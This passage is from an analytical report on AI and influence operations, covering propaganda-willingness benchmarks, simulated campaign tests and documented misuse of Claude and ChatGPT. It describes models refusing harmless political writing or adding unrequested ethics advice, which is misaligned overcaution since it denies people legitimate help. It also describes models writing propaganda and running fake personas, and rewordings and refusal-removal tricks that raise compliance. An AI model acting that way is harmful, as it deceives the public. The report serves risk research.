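| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 0.5% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 0.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 0.0% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.9% | 0.2% | 96% | 80% |
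| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.4% | 0.1% | 97% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3% | 17.3% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.2% | 1.5% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 34.3% | 2.1% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 15.8% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 4.2% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.4% | 6.1% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.7% | 9.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 3B | 12.1% | 66.5% | 95% | 94% |
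| Ministral 8B | 11.4% | 63.5% | 97% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 62.2% | 96% | 98% |

A model's score is much more closely related to which company made it than to its size. Mistral's three models are all near the bottom and Anthropic's three are all at the top. Newer versions aren't necessarily stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

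Requests for a post got the most compliance when they were not disguised, so an operator who feeds in claims one after another would do at least as well as one who invents a cover story.

A model can raise its integrity score without refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it scored 55.5% because many of its posts toned the claim down, and it often pointed out that the claim was false or doubtful. A post that calls its own claim doubtful is of little use to a propagandist, but a toned-down one might still be useful, especially in a campaign meant only to keep a subject in the news.

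The judge agreed with human reviewers on whether a model had complied in 92.3% of cases, and on the exact category in 84.6%. Its mistakes are probably concentrated in borderline posts, because if it had wrongly counted 7.7% of every model's refusals as compliance, Opus 4.8 would almost certainly have scored above 3%. Such errors can't explain the much larger gap between the Claude and Ministral models, but the one-point difference between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 is too small to be meaningful.

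The models in InfoOps Bench had no tools, so they couldn't search the web, open an account, publish a post or read the replies. The tester supplied the claim, and each request produced one piece of text in English. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model is willing to write propaganda, not whether it is willing or able to run a campaign. A high integrity score may not carry over to an agent, since Grok 4.20 behaved so differently in chat and on AgentHarm. Quelle and colleagues also expect more compliance in languages other than English.

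### Refusing ordinary political writing

A model that refused every request naming a politician would get an almost perfect integrity score, but it couldn't help a town council candidate with legitimate posts. Quelle and colleagues tested for this kind of over-refusal by requesting posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. The Claude models produced an acceptable post only 70% to 72% of the time. Haiku 4.5 tended to add unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Its first place therefore comes partly from caution about politics in general.

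A fairer measure is the gap between how often a model writes the harmless posts and how often it writes the propaganda. Kimi K3 has the largest gap of the 17 models, at 63 points, followed by Sonnet 5 at 62 and Haiku 4.5 at 61. GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 51 points. The Ministral models have gaps of only 5 to 8 points because they fulfil nearly all requests of both kinds.

Quelle and colleagues conclude that political censorship accounts for part of the integrity scores of Kimi K3, the leading model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column of the table covers requests based on 50 claims that are critical of China but well founded, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Kimi K3 wrote posts for 24% of these requests, compared with 88% for the harmless facts. In 55 of 200 cases, its provider's filter blocked the request before the model could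 answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 18%, compared with 96% for the harmless facts. GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, had nearly the same rate for both.

The InfoOps requests are similar to requests for ordinary political writing. Each prompt contains a claim and a request for a post, and many sincere people share false claims that began in Russian state media. A misled pensioner and a propaganda office may type the same words, so the model can't distinguish them. Refusing both or correcting the claim for both is reasonable if the claim is plainly false. But if the claim is an opinion, such as that further support for Ukraine is futile, there may be nothing to correct, and a refusal would mostly deny help to people who sincerely hold that view.

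### How far open-weight models will go

In *How Far Will They Go?*, Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully 31 models that anyone can run on their own hardware would express political opinions. They wrote 90 statements on ten American political topics, including abortion, gun policy and immigration, with nine positions per topic from the extreme left to the extreme right. Each model had to turn each statement into an engaging post of up to 280 characters, ten times over, and a judge model scored from 0 to 9 how faithfully each post expressed the opinion. The researchers call a model's average score, divided by nine, its Overton window, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion.

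The models averaged 0.853 out of 1 without a jailbreak. Most would therefore write nearly anything on the list, including positions the researchers had made deliberately inflammatory. In 29 of the 31 models, however, the range of positions extended further left than right, and the gap was widest on subjects such as immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. An operator who wanted to promote both sides of an argument, as the Internet Research Agency did in Houston, might need a different model for each side.

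Larger models were often less willing. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 0.93 at 2 billion parameters to 0.62 at 27 billion, then rose somewhat in the largest versions. Falcon-H1 still scored above 0.96 at 34 billion parameters. Ruiz and colleagues think that how a developer trains a model after its initial training matters more than the model's architecture.

They also tried seven simple ways of rewording the request to increase compliance. Giving the model examples worked best, raising the average to 0.936. Four of the seven lowered it, because the attempts at persuasion made some models more suspicious. A rewording that worked on one model often failed on another of similar size, so an operator would have to test each model separately, which is tedious but not difficult.

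A refusal and an off-topic post both score zero, so Gemma-3-1B's score of 0.25 could come from strict safeguards or from the model being too small to follow the instructions. The judge agreed well with the consensus of human reviewers on 210 posts, but the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. As in InfoOps Bench, the models wrote single posts and had no tools.

The third premise depends less on the average model than on the most willing one that can do the job, since an operator needs only one. The Ministral models would write about nine in ten of the propaganda posts and often made the claims worse, but they are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and these tests give no evidence that they could manage forty personas for six weeks. Kimi K3, a much more capable open-weight model, wrote about a quarter of the posts as requested. An operator who wanted the rest could try to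 train it not to refuse, or use it to plan the campaign and have a smaller model write the posts.

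## Ability to run a campaign: tests of whole operations

A model that will write propaganda may still be unable to manage forty personas for six weeks. Researchers test for this by giving an agent an entire campaign to run on a simulated social network and observing what it does.

### What a campaign test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent could lower a town's trust in its mayor. A good test would have six features.

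1. The agent does its own planning. It receives the goal and has to choose the audience, the messages and the schedule.
2. It has to obtain accounts, and it can lose them.
3. It gets the feedback a real operator would get, such as replies and view counts.
4. Something changes partway through, so the agent has to adapt.
5. There is an audience, which is free to ignore the posts.
6. The researchers also run the same town for the same weeks without the campaign.

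The last feature matters because trust in the mayor might fall anyway, for instance after a burst water main. A stricter test would add a run in which a plain script operates the same accounts. Without that run, an effect might come simply from having forty extra accounts in town, regardless of who or what controlled them.

### Anthropic's campaign test

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes the most detailed published test by a developer. The company tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

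The test first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) The model works inside an agent framework with tools for simulated social media platforms, and it gets one of two assignments. In the voter suppression scenario, it must run a fake grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for one candidate. In the domestic polarization scenario, it must find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.

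To measure capability apart from refusal, Anthropic gives these assignments to a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less of the training that makes it refuse. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary of the April card, each scenario had 70 success criteria. Mythos Preview met 59.5% of them on voter suppression and 42.1% on polarization, while the older Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Mythos Preview's average over the two scenarios was 51%, consistent with the statement about completing more than half, and Opus 4.6's was 44%.

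Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview would still need substantial human direction for most steps. It was weak at managing personas and networks, coordinating content delivery, and deceiving people individually on a large scale. Unnamed outside evaluators agreed.

Anthropic used a harder version of the test for Claude Opus 5 in July. To create an account, the model now had to find a phone number and an email address. It could read the replies to its own posts, which it apparently could not do before. In some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective halfway through. As in the earlier version, the simulated platforms banned accounts and limited how often they could post. The hardest level called for more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels. The table gives the median score at the hardest level,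 out of 32 points.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 "well below" what an autonomous operation requires, although the model scored about three-quarters of the available points. Mythos 5.1 scored around nine-tenths, and Anthropic now says the helpful-only version is operationally capable of running influence campaigns, but that their effects on real people are unproven.

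Anthropic has defined two tiers for judging whether that crosses a danger threshold. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit people's trust on its own, and to change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

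The card doesn't specify what the 10% is a percentage of. If it means working hours, an operator who spends 45 minutes a day supervising work that would otherwise take eight hours is just within the limit.

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The test seems to be saturated, meaning that the model scores so close to the maximum that it could be more capable than its score shows. The audience also consists of users simulated by Claude, so the score could exaggerate how much the model would influence real people. Because the score could be far off in either direction, it offers little reassurance.

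Judged by the six features, this is a strong test of whether an agent can carry out a campaign, because it covers planning, obtaining and losing accounts, feedback and changes of plan. It is a much weaker test of whether the campaign works, because the published score measures execution against a rubric and Anthropic reports no comparison run without a campaign. The weeks are also simulated, so passing does not show that an agent could recover from a real login reset like Moltbook's.

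The fully trained models refused both scenarios, as in earlier releases, but these assignments openly violate Anthropic's rules. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, which include distributing harmful content, so it might help with a campaign if the request were presented differently. Outsiders can't download the helpful-only version, so the capability scores matter to them mainly as a forecast. If open-weight models remain less than a year behind, some operators may have a comparable model by the second half of 2027.

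September's scores are not the newest either. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and its system card covers malicious influence campaigns, according to the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, do not appear to have published an equivalent test. The institute's best-known research on influence measures how much a chatbot can change people's minds in conversation, which is a different skill from keeping a network of accounts running.

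### What safety frameworks require

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The main developers' frameworks differ in how they treat influence campaigns.

Anthropic's two tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code is more relevant here because it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The code doesn't require a simulated campaign, so a developer could satisfy it with other kinds of evidence.

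OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, published in 2023. The company said it would instead address persuasion through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. An OpenAI model could therefore run a simulated campaign perfectly without crossing any persuasion threshold in the framework. The change is defensible if the danger depends mostly on who uses a model and how widely their posts spread, since a test before release can't measure either. But investigations of misuse only begin after someone has started using the model, and they can't cover open-weight copies running on private machines.

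Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It concerns models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with the model. This wording fits a persuasive chatbot better than an agent that manages a campaign. A model that ran forty accounts flawlessly but wrote only moderately persuasive posts might fall below the threshold, even though Anthropic's definition of Tier 1 could cover that model.

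### CounterCloud

People were building automated campaigns before developers tested whether models could run them. In 2023, someone using the name Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that monitored articles and tweets, including some from Russian state media, and used OpenAI's models to write rebuttals. It credited the rebuttal articles to invented journalists. Wired reported in August 2023 that the project had cost about $400.

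CounterCloud was an early demonstration that software could produce a finished response to a hostile article without a person writing any of it, and that this automated production was cheap. Paw didn't publish the output to a general audience, so the project had no readers to respond to and no removals to recover from. Of the six features, it had a little planning and almost none of the others.

### Ten operators who know their teammates

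A campaign also needs its accounts to work together. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents would coordinate without a person telling them how. The study used a simulated Twitter-like network of 50 users, all run by language models. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, with half leaning towards the campaign's message and half against it.

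Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an agent saw recommended posts, looked at how its own earlier posts had done, and chose whether to post, comment, share or follow someone. Orlando and colleagues varied only what the operators knew:

- With a common goal, each operator knew the objective but not who else was working on it.
- With teammate awareness, each operator also had a list of its partners and still made its own decisions.
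- With collective decision-making, the operators met in a private channel every five rounds to review their results. Each made three recommendations, and a separate agent reduced these 30 suggestions to the five most common.

The researchers then looked for signs of coordination that others have found in real operations. They measured network density, which is the share of possible links that exist. Ten operators have 90 possible follows among them, so 45 actual follows would give a density of 0.5. The researchers also measured how similar the operators' posts were and how often the operators shared the same material.

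Coordination grew as the operator agents learned more about each other. Their network became denser, they reciprocated each other's engagement more often, their stories became more alike, and their sharing became more synchronized. The hashtag also caught on earlier and spread further. Most of the increase came from giving the agents a list of their teammates, which produced nearly as much coordination as the meetings did. Someone running a campaign might therefore not need an elaborate planning system, because naming each agent's partners in its instructions could produce most of the coordination.

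Orlando and colleagues ran each condition only three times, which is too few to tell "nearly as much" from "exactly as much". It is also not very surprising that an agent with the goal of spreading a hashtag starts sharing other accounts' posts once it learns that they have the same goal. A later version of the experiment used 500 agents, which is closer to a real network but still tiny.

There was no run without operators for comparison, but the choice of hashtag partly makes up for this. Only the operators knew the hashtag at the start, so its use by ordinary users must trace back to the campaign. But using a hashtag is weak evidence of agreement, since an opponent may use it to mock the candidate.

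Better coordination may also have made the campaign easier to detect. Orlando and colleagues took several of their measures from research on detecting real influence operations, where dense clusters, similar wording and synchronized sharing are signs of a network. The simulation had no investigators, but on a real platform an operator might be better off with agents that didn't know each other. The campaign would grow more slowly, with less risk of losing all the accounts at once.

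### IO Factory

Olejnik and colleagues' simulator, IO Factory, has the best comparison of any of these tests. Its main runs use Gemma 4 31B to simulate 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. A manager agent with no public account reads reports on the campaign and sends private guidance to the operators.

The campaign passes through ten phases.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operators study the population and its network |
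| Narrative design | The manager and operators draft messages |
| Infrastructure | Operators establish a presence with ordinary activity |
| Content production | The first campaign posts appear |
| Laundering | Operators relay and cross-reference the material |
| Integration | They bring it into conversations with civilians |
| Amplification | They repeat it and try to widen its reach |
| Absorption | Operators step back while civilians keep encountering it |
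| Adaptation | The manager reviews progress and can return to an earlier phase |
| Evaluation | Publishing stops and the system compiles the results |

Every civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for each belief under study, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a post that qualifies for measurement, a model acting as judge rates the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, along with its own confidence. A fixed formula then sets the change in the civilian's score:

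$$\Delta = p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma$$

Here *p* is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, *r* shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before, λ is how fast this kind of belief changes, *d* is the direction in which the post pushes and γ is the judge's confidence. For example, if a post attacking the town council has a persuasiveness of 0.6, the civilian trusts its source at 0.5 and the judge's confidence is 0.8, then with *u* and *r* at 1, λ at 0.1 and *d* at −1, the civilian's trust in the council falls by 0.024. If each repeat halves the effect, a third viewing lowers it by another 0.006.

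Olejnik and colleagues run each simulated population twice, once with operators and once without, and call the difference directional lift:

$$L = q\left[(\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_0)_{\text{active}} - (\bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_0)_{\text{baseline}}\right]$$

The bars denote averages over all civilians, 0 and *T* mark the start and end of the run, and *q* is 1 if the campaign's goal is to raise the belief and −1 if it is to lower it. Suppose the goal is to lower trust, and average trust falls from 6.0 to 5.5 in the run with operators and from 6.0 to 5.8 in the run without them. The campaign's lift is −1 × (−0.5 + 0.2), or 0.3. Looking only at the run with operators would attribute the full drop of 0.5 to the campaign.

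One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects at the same time. Over 13 pairs of runs, it achieved average lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. A separate campaign against trust in public institutions achieved 0.336. All three results were statistically significant, which means the simulator produces them reliably, but they are small. The largest is about 3.4% of the scale. The campaign that achieved it had one operator for every ten civilians, and the system processed about 60 exposures per civilian. At that ratio, a campaign aimed at a town of 50,000 would need 5,000 fake accounts.

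Operators reached about half of the civilians, but civilians rarely passed on the operators' posts. The campaign worked mostly through direct contact, which was possible because the 1,000 operators were already in the network. By the end, 42.6% of the civilians' measured posts discussed public institutions, but the researchers didn't measure this in the runs without operators, so it's unclear how much of that discussion the campaign caused.

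The lack of a scripted run matters more here than anywhere else. The baseline removes the 1,000 operators, so the lift measures the effect of adding them, but not how much of that effect came from the manager's adaptations or the operators' choices. A thousand scripted accounts repeating one well-written complaint about the council might have had as large an effect.

The manager's reports in IO Factory also include how far civilians' beliefs have moved, which no real operator would know. IO Factory therefore tests adaptation under unusually favourable conditions. Its operators also face no moderation, which Olejnik and colleagues list as something to add. Anthropic's test is closer to a real campaign in both respects, although its results provide less information about the audience.

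### Was it the first fully autonomous operation?

Olejnik's blog post about the project, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, makes a bigger claim than the paper does. He writes that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign" and presents this as a threat to platforms and public institutions. In the paper, he and his colleagues ask whether a simulator can represent a campaign as a traceable process, and they state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness.

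The agents were autonomous in the sense that nobody approved individual posts during a run. The manager revised its guidance and the operators picked their own actions. Before each run, people chose the belief to influence, which way to shift it, and the limits on what operators could do.

The word "fully" is harder to defend, because the researchers fixed the ten phases in advance and a controller program moved the campaign to the next phase when it met set conditions. Operators could choose only from the actions permitted in each phase, and the controller checked every choice before it took effect. The system also supplied an audience whose opinions it could measure. A real operation would have to arrange many of these things itself. By the definition of autonomy used for agents, IO Factory's agents chose many of the steps, but people had designed the sequence.

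The blog post and the paper also differ on the largest run, which had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Olejnik describes runs of that size as consistent with the smaller ones. The paper uses the run only to show that the system works at that scale, and takes its evidence about beliefs from the matched runs with 10,000 civilians.

Earlier work weakens IO Factory's claim to be "first". Anthropic reported end-to-end campaign tests in April 2026, and Orlando and colleagues' operators had already chosen their own actions without human guidance in 2025. IO Factory is more distinctive for linking every change in belief to a particular post and exposure, at a scale large enough to make the matched comparison informative. This makes it useful for studying defences, since a researcher can change the feed or add a counter-campaign and see which step between a post and a change in belief fails.

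None of these tests was a real-world operation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Walulya, October 2026), an analysis of the risks to African countries, reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms run influence operations at scale. It also notes that gaps in training data for African languages may limit such campaigns while weakening the defences against them. An agent that scores well in one simulated society may therefore not do as well with an audience in Mali or Ethiopia.

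### A campaign that mostly follows rules

Another simulator has something close to the missing scripted campaign. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to decide when hostile accounts act. The researchers varied the hostile share of a 1,000-account network from 0% to 45% and ran each setting five times.

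They compared three strategies. In "narrative release", a person chooses a story in advance and the hostile accounts spread it through ordinary posts and replies. In "narrative support", the accounts watch the discussion, find the dominant story and boost it with posts, replies, likes and shares. In "counter-narrative reaction", the accounts find the dominant story and promote a competing one in replies to posts that support it.

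The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the text. In the last two methods, it also identified the dominant story and judged whether each new post matched it, and in the third it invented the competing story. But the rules determined what happened after each judgment, so these methods are much less autonomous than IO Factory.

The hostile accounts still moved simulated beliefs. With narrative release, they reached more than 80% of ordinary users when hostile accounts made up 30% of the network, and nearly all ordinary users at 45%. At these higher shares, agreement with the story rose. At low shares, agreement fell over time, but more slowly than in the runs with no hostile accounts. Without those runs for comparison, a small campaign would have seemed to backfire.

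A simulated audience's opinions can shift without an autonomous agent running the campaign, which makes it harder to treat IO Factory's lift as evidence for autonomy. An agent would presumably add the ability to produce the same shift with fewer accounts, or to keep going after losing some, but neither study tested that.

Buitrago López and colleagues found that supporting an existing story reached the most users and that counter-messaging changed beliefs the most. However, each campaign covered a different subject. The release campaign was about immigration, the support campaign about relations between China, Europe and the United States, and the counter-messaging about the war in Ukraine. Counter-messaging may have changed beliefs the most because beliefs about the war were easier to shift. The researchers warn that the ranking applies only to these scenarios.

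Their main measure of belief change is also limited, because it gives the size of a change but not its direction. They ask a model, playing each user, five questions about the story before and after exposure. They then normalize the two sets of answers and calculate how far apart they are, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. If normalizing means scaling the five answers to add up to 1, a user whose answers all rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would register no change, because both sets become identical. The average agreement scores, which the researchers also report for narrative release, don't have this problem.

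### Do simulated audiences tell us anything?

The table compares the four main tests on the six features.

| Test | Planning | Accounts | Feedback | Adaptation | Audience | Run without the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | By the agent | Agent obtains them and can lose them | Replies and metrics | To bans, posting limits and new orders | Users simulated by Claude | None reported |
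| Orlando and colleagues | Agents choose actions towards a set goal | Supplied | Reactions to posts | From round to round, with meetings in one condition | 40 simulated users | None, but the hashtag starts unknown |
| Olejnik and colleagues | By agents, within fixed phases | Supplied | Includes the audience's beliefs | Manager revises guidance | 10,000 simulated civilians | Yes |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | Mostly by people | Supplied | Other users' posts, in two methods | By fixed rules | Up to 1,000 simulated users | Yes |

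No row has every feature, and every audience is made up of language models. Critics can reasonably object that such an audience shows how models respond to other models, not how people would. Simulated users read what the software shows them, whereas real people may scroll past a post, misread it or be busy with something else. If the same model writes the propaganda and judges its persuasiveness, it may favour its own style. The objection is stronger for IO Factory, because its formula guarantees some shift in a civilian's views whenever a civilian with any trust in the source sees a relevant post that the judge finds persuasive. The researchers determined the size of that shift when they set the formula's weights.

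The researchers accept much of this. Olejnik and colleagues say the judge's ratings measure persuasion only within the simulator, and they call for checks against human ratings. They argue that the ratings are still useful for comparing two runs because the same judge scores both. Buitrago López and colleagues add that nobody can rerun a real campaign with twice as many accounts, but researchers can do this in a simulator in an afternoon. Orlando and colleagues focus on how operators coordinate, so the 40 simulated users matter less to their study.

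Comparing campaigns protects against only some of the judge's errors. If the judge rates every post as twice as persuasive as it is, the lifts will be too large, but the better campaign will usually still come out ahead. If it overrates only angry posts, an angry campaign may beat a friendly one that would have done better with people. Using the same judge for both campaigns doesn't remove that error, because their posts differ in tone.

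Researchers would have more reason to trust a simulator if it reproduced the known outcome of a real campaign. A good candidate would be the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. IO Factory's operators, by contrast, moved all three beliefs they targeted. If the simulator showed a clear effect even with the Russian campaign's posts and audience, its simulated civilians would be too easily persuaded.

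The objection weakens the evidence about execution much less, because whether an agent replaces a banned account, keeps to its schedule or changes its message after new orders doesn't depend on whether the readers are real. Anthropic's results are the strongest evidence yet for the second premise, that a model can keep up the work of a campaign for weeks with little human help. However, they came from a model that outsiders can't use, running on platforms that Anthropic built, and the weeks were simulated.

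## How autonomous the documented campaigns were

In 2025 Anthropic exposed a commercial operation that sold influence to clients through about 100 fake social media accounts. Its operators had Claude write the accounts' posts, as many other operators were already doing. They also let it decide when an account should react to a real person's post, and whether to like, share or comment on it. The model therefore had some autonomy, and the people it interacted with were real, unlike those in the simulators.

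The autonomy was narrow, though. Running a campaign involves at least choosing the goal, writing, posting, reading the results and changing the plan. The clients chose the goals. Claude wrote the posts and decided when to react, and ordinary software carried out its decisions. Anthropic described Claude reading the posts it reacted to, but not the much harder task of noticing after three weeks that a client's message isn't working.

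The table breaks down the main cases since then in the same way. "Unclear" means the public evidence doesn't settle who did the job.

| Campaign | Chose the goal | Wrote | Posted | Read the results | Changed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence for hire, 2025 | Clients | Claude | Software, when Claude chose to react | Claude, one post at a time | Unclear |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Operators | Hired researchers; ChatGPT wrote forgeries | People | People; ChatGPT drafted the reports | People |
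| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Operators | Operators, with ChatGPT | Editors of real publications | People; ChatGPT drafted the reports | People |
| Fake news for Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | One operator | Claude, in fixed batches | A script, on a schedule | Unclear | The operator, if anyone |
| 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002) | An advertising agency, probably for clients | Claude | Software | Unclear | Unclear |
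| Malaysian election platform (GTG-84005) | A vendor and its customers | Claude | Software built with Claude | People, from dashboards | People |
| UAE-directed persona (GTG-84002) | One operator, for officials | Claude | Accounts the operator paid for | Unclear | The operator |
| Iranian exile opposition (GTG-84006) | Staff of opposition media | A shared agent | Software; the agent in private chats | The agent, within a chat | People, by editing its memory |
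| Israeli comment network | A commercial operator | An AI model | Automated accounts | Software, one post at a time | Unclear |
| IntelEye (Israel) | The company | Agents | Agents | The company | Unclear |
| Iranian network in the New York Times | State-backed operators | Agents | Agents | Unclear | Unclear |

People chose the goal in every campaign, and models did most of the writing. The last two columns have the most gaps, partly because no investigator sees a whole campaign. Anthropic can see an operator use Claude to plan and write, but not what happens to the material afterward. Meta sees the accounts and their posts, but usually not the prompts used to produce them.

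Operators also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the people behind A2Z, a campaign OpenAI disrupted in 2024, to an operation that Anthropic exposed earlier in 2025, probably the influence-for-hire business. The Russian operators of another campaign, Stop News, tried to use other companies' tools for their videos, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

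All the influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report ran on Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. None used the Mythos class, which did best in Anthropic's own campaign test. The documented cases therefore show what operators did with models somewhat weaker than the best now available.

### Campaigns that people still ran

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns that resemble the Internet Research Agency's PeaceData website more than any simulated campaign. In the first, Dark Clark, Russian operators set up a fake research centre devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people to do its research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and that they, not ChatGPT,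 produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for the scripts of audio recordings.

The second campaign, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to offer articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft pitches to editors, and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. But people ran the campaign throughout, and real editors decided whether to publish each article, so its 15-month run is not evidence that an agent could sustain a campaign for that long.

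In both campaigns, ChatGPT helped write internal reports. This was apparently the main use for the Russian accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Reporting to a superior is part of assessing results, but here people supplied the results and the model wrote them up. Staff who report on their own work have a reason to exaggerate. In their reports, the operatives claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. An agent that relied on such reports for feedback would inherit any exaggerations in them.

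OpenAI judged that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". That description also fits some of its other cases from 2026. OpenAI traced one Russian operation to a website called the International Burke Institute, which claimed a long list of famous experts. ChatGPT wrote social media posts to promote the site, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from it were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably based in China, who asked ChatGPT for a script to automate logging in to accounts and interacting with posts.

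State media organisations used Claude in much the same way. Anthropic removed four accounts (GTG-24015) whose users supplied material to the Russian outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Claude did the work of a sub-editor, for example turning Moldovan news and polling data into slanted articles in Russian, while human editors continued to run the newsroom. Three Iranian propaganda institutions (GTG-34001) had Claude draft campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets. This was closer to planning, but at one of those institutions commanders decided what to do with the plans, and dozens of paid activists in several provinces repackaged and spread material.

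In GTG-04001, a Russian operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, Claude used the operator's scoring system to evaluate staff articles and recommended which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the system rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. A model can therefore do a manager's job without controlling the campaign, because someone else decides what counts as good work.

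### Fixed production lines

Some of the campaigns that needed the least human attention also had very little autonomy. One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran the campaign GTG-54006 in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. On every run, a program named fake_news_3.py requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which matches 100 runs of the program. The operator turned the output into videos, and a second script queued them on YouTube a month or more ahead.

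Anthropic says the operation ran "semi-autonomously". Strictly speaking, it was automated rather than autonomous, since a video queued in April for a day in May can't respond to what viewers write in between. The operator could leave the system alone for weeks precisely because it didn't respond to its audience. So how long a campaign runs unattended is poor evidence of how autonomous it is, since a script that takes no feedback may run longer than a capable agent.

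The 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002) were a larger operation of the same kind. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. Claude produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, writing some from scratch and rewriting others from real journalism. The prompts specified the format in detail, including three or four internal links per article.

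The model made choices within each article, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which no simple script could do. But there is little sign that it decided what the network as a whole should cover. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Seventy agents with separate editorial judgment are unlikely to have done that by chance. A single agent running all the sites could have, but so could an ordinary publishing program, and the fixed prompts make the program more likely.

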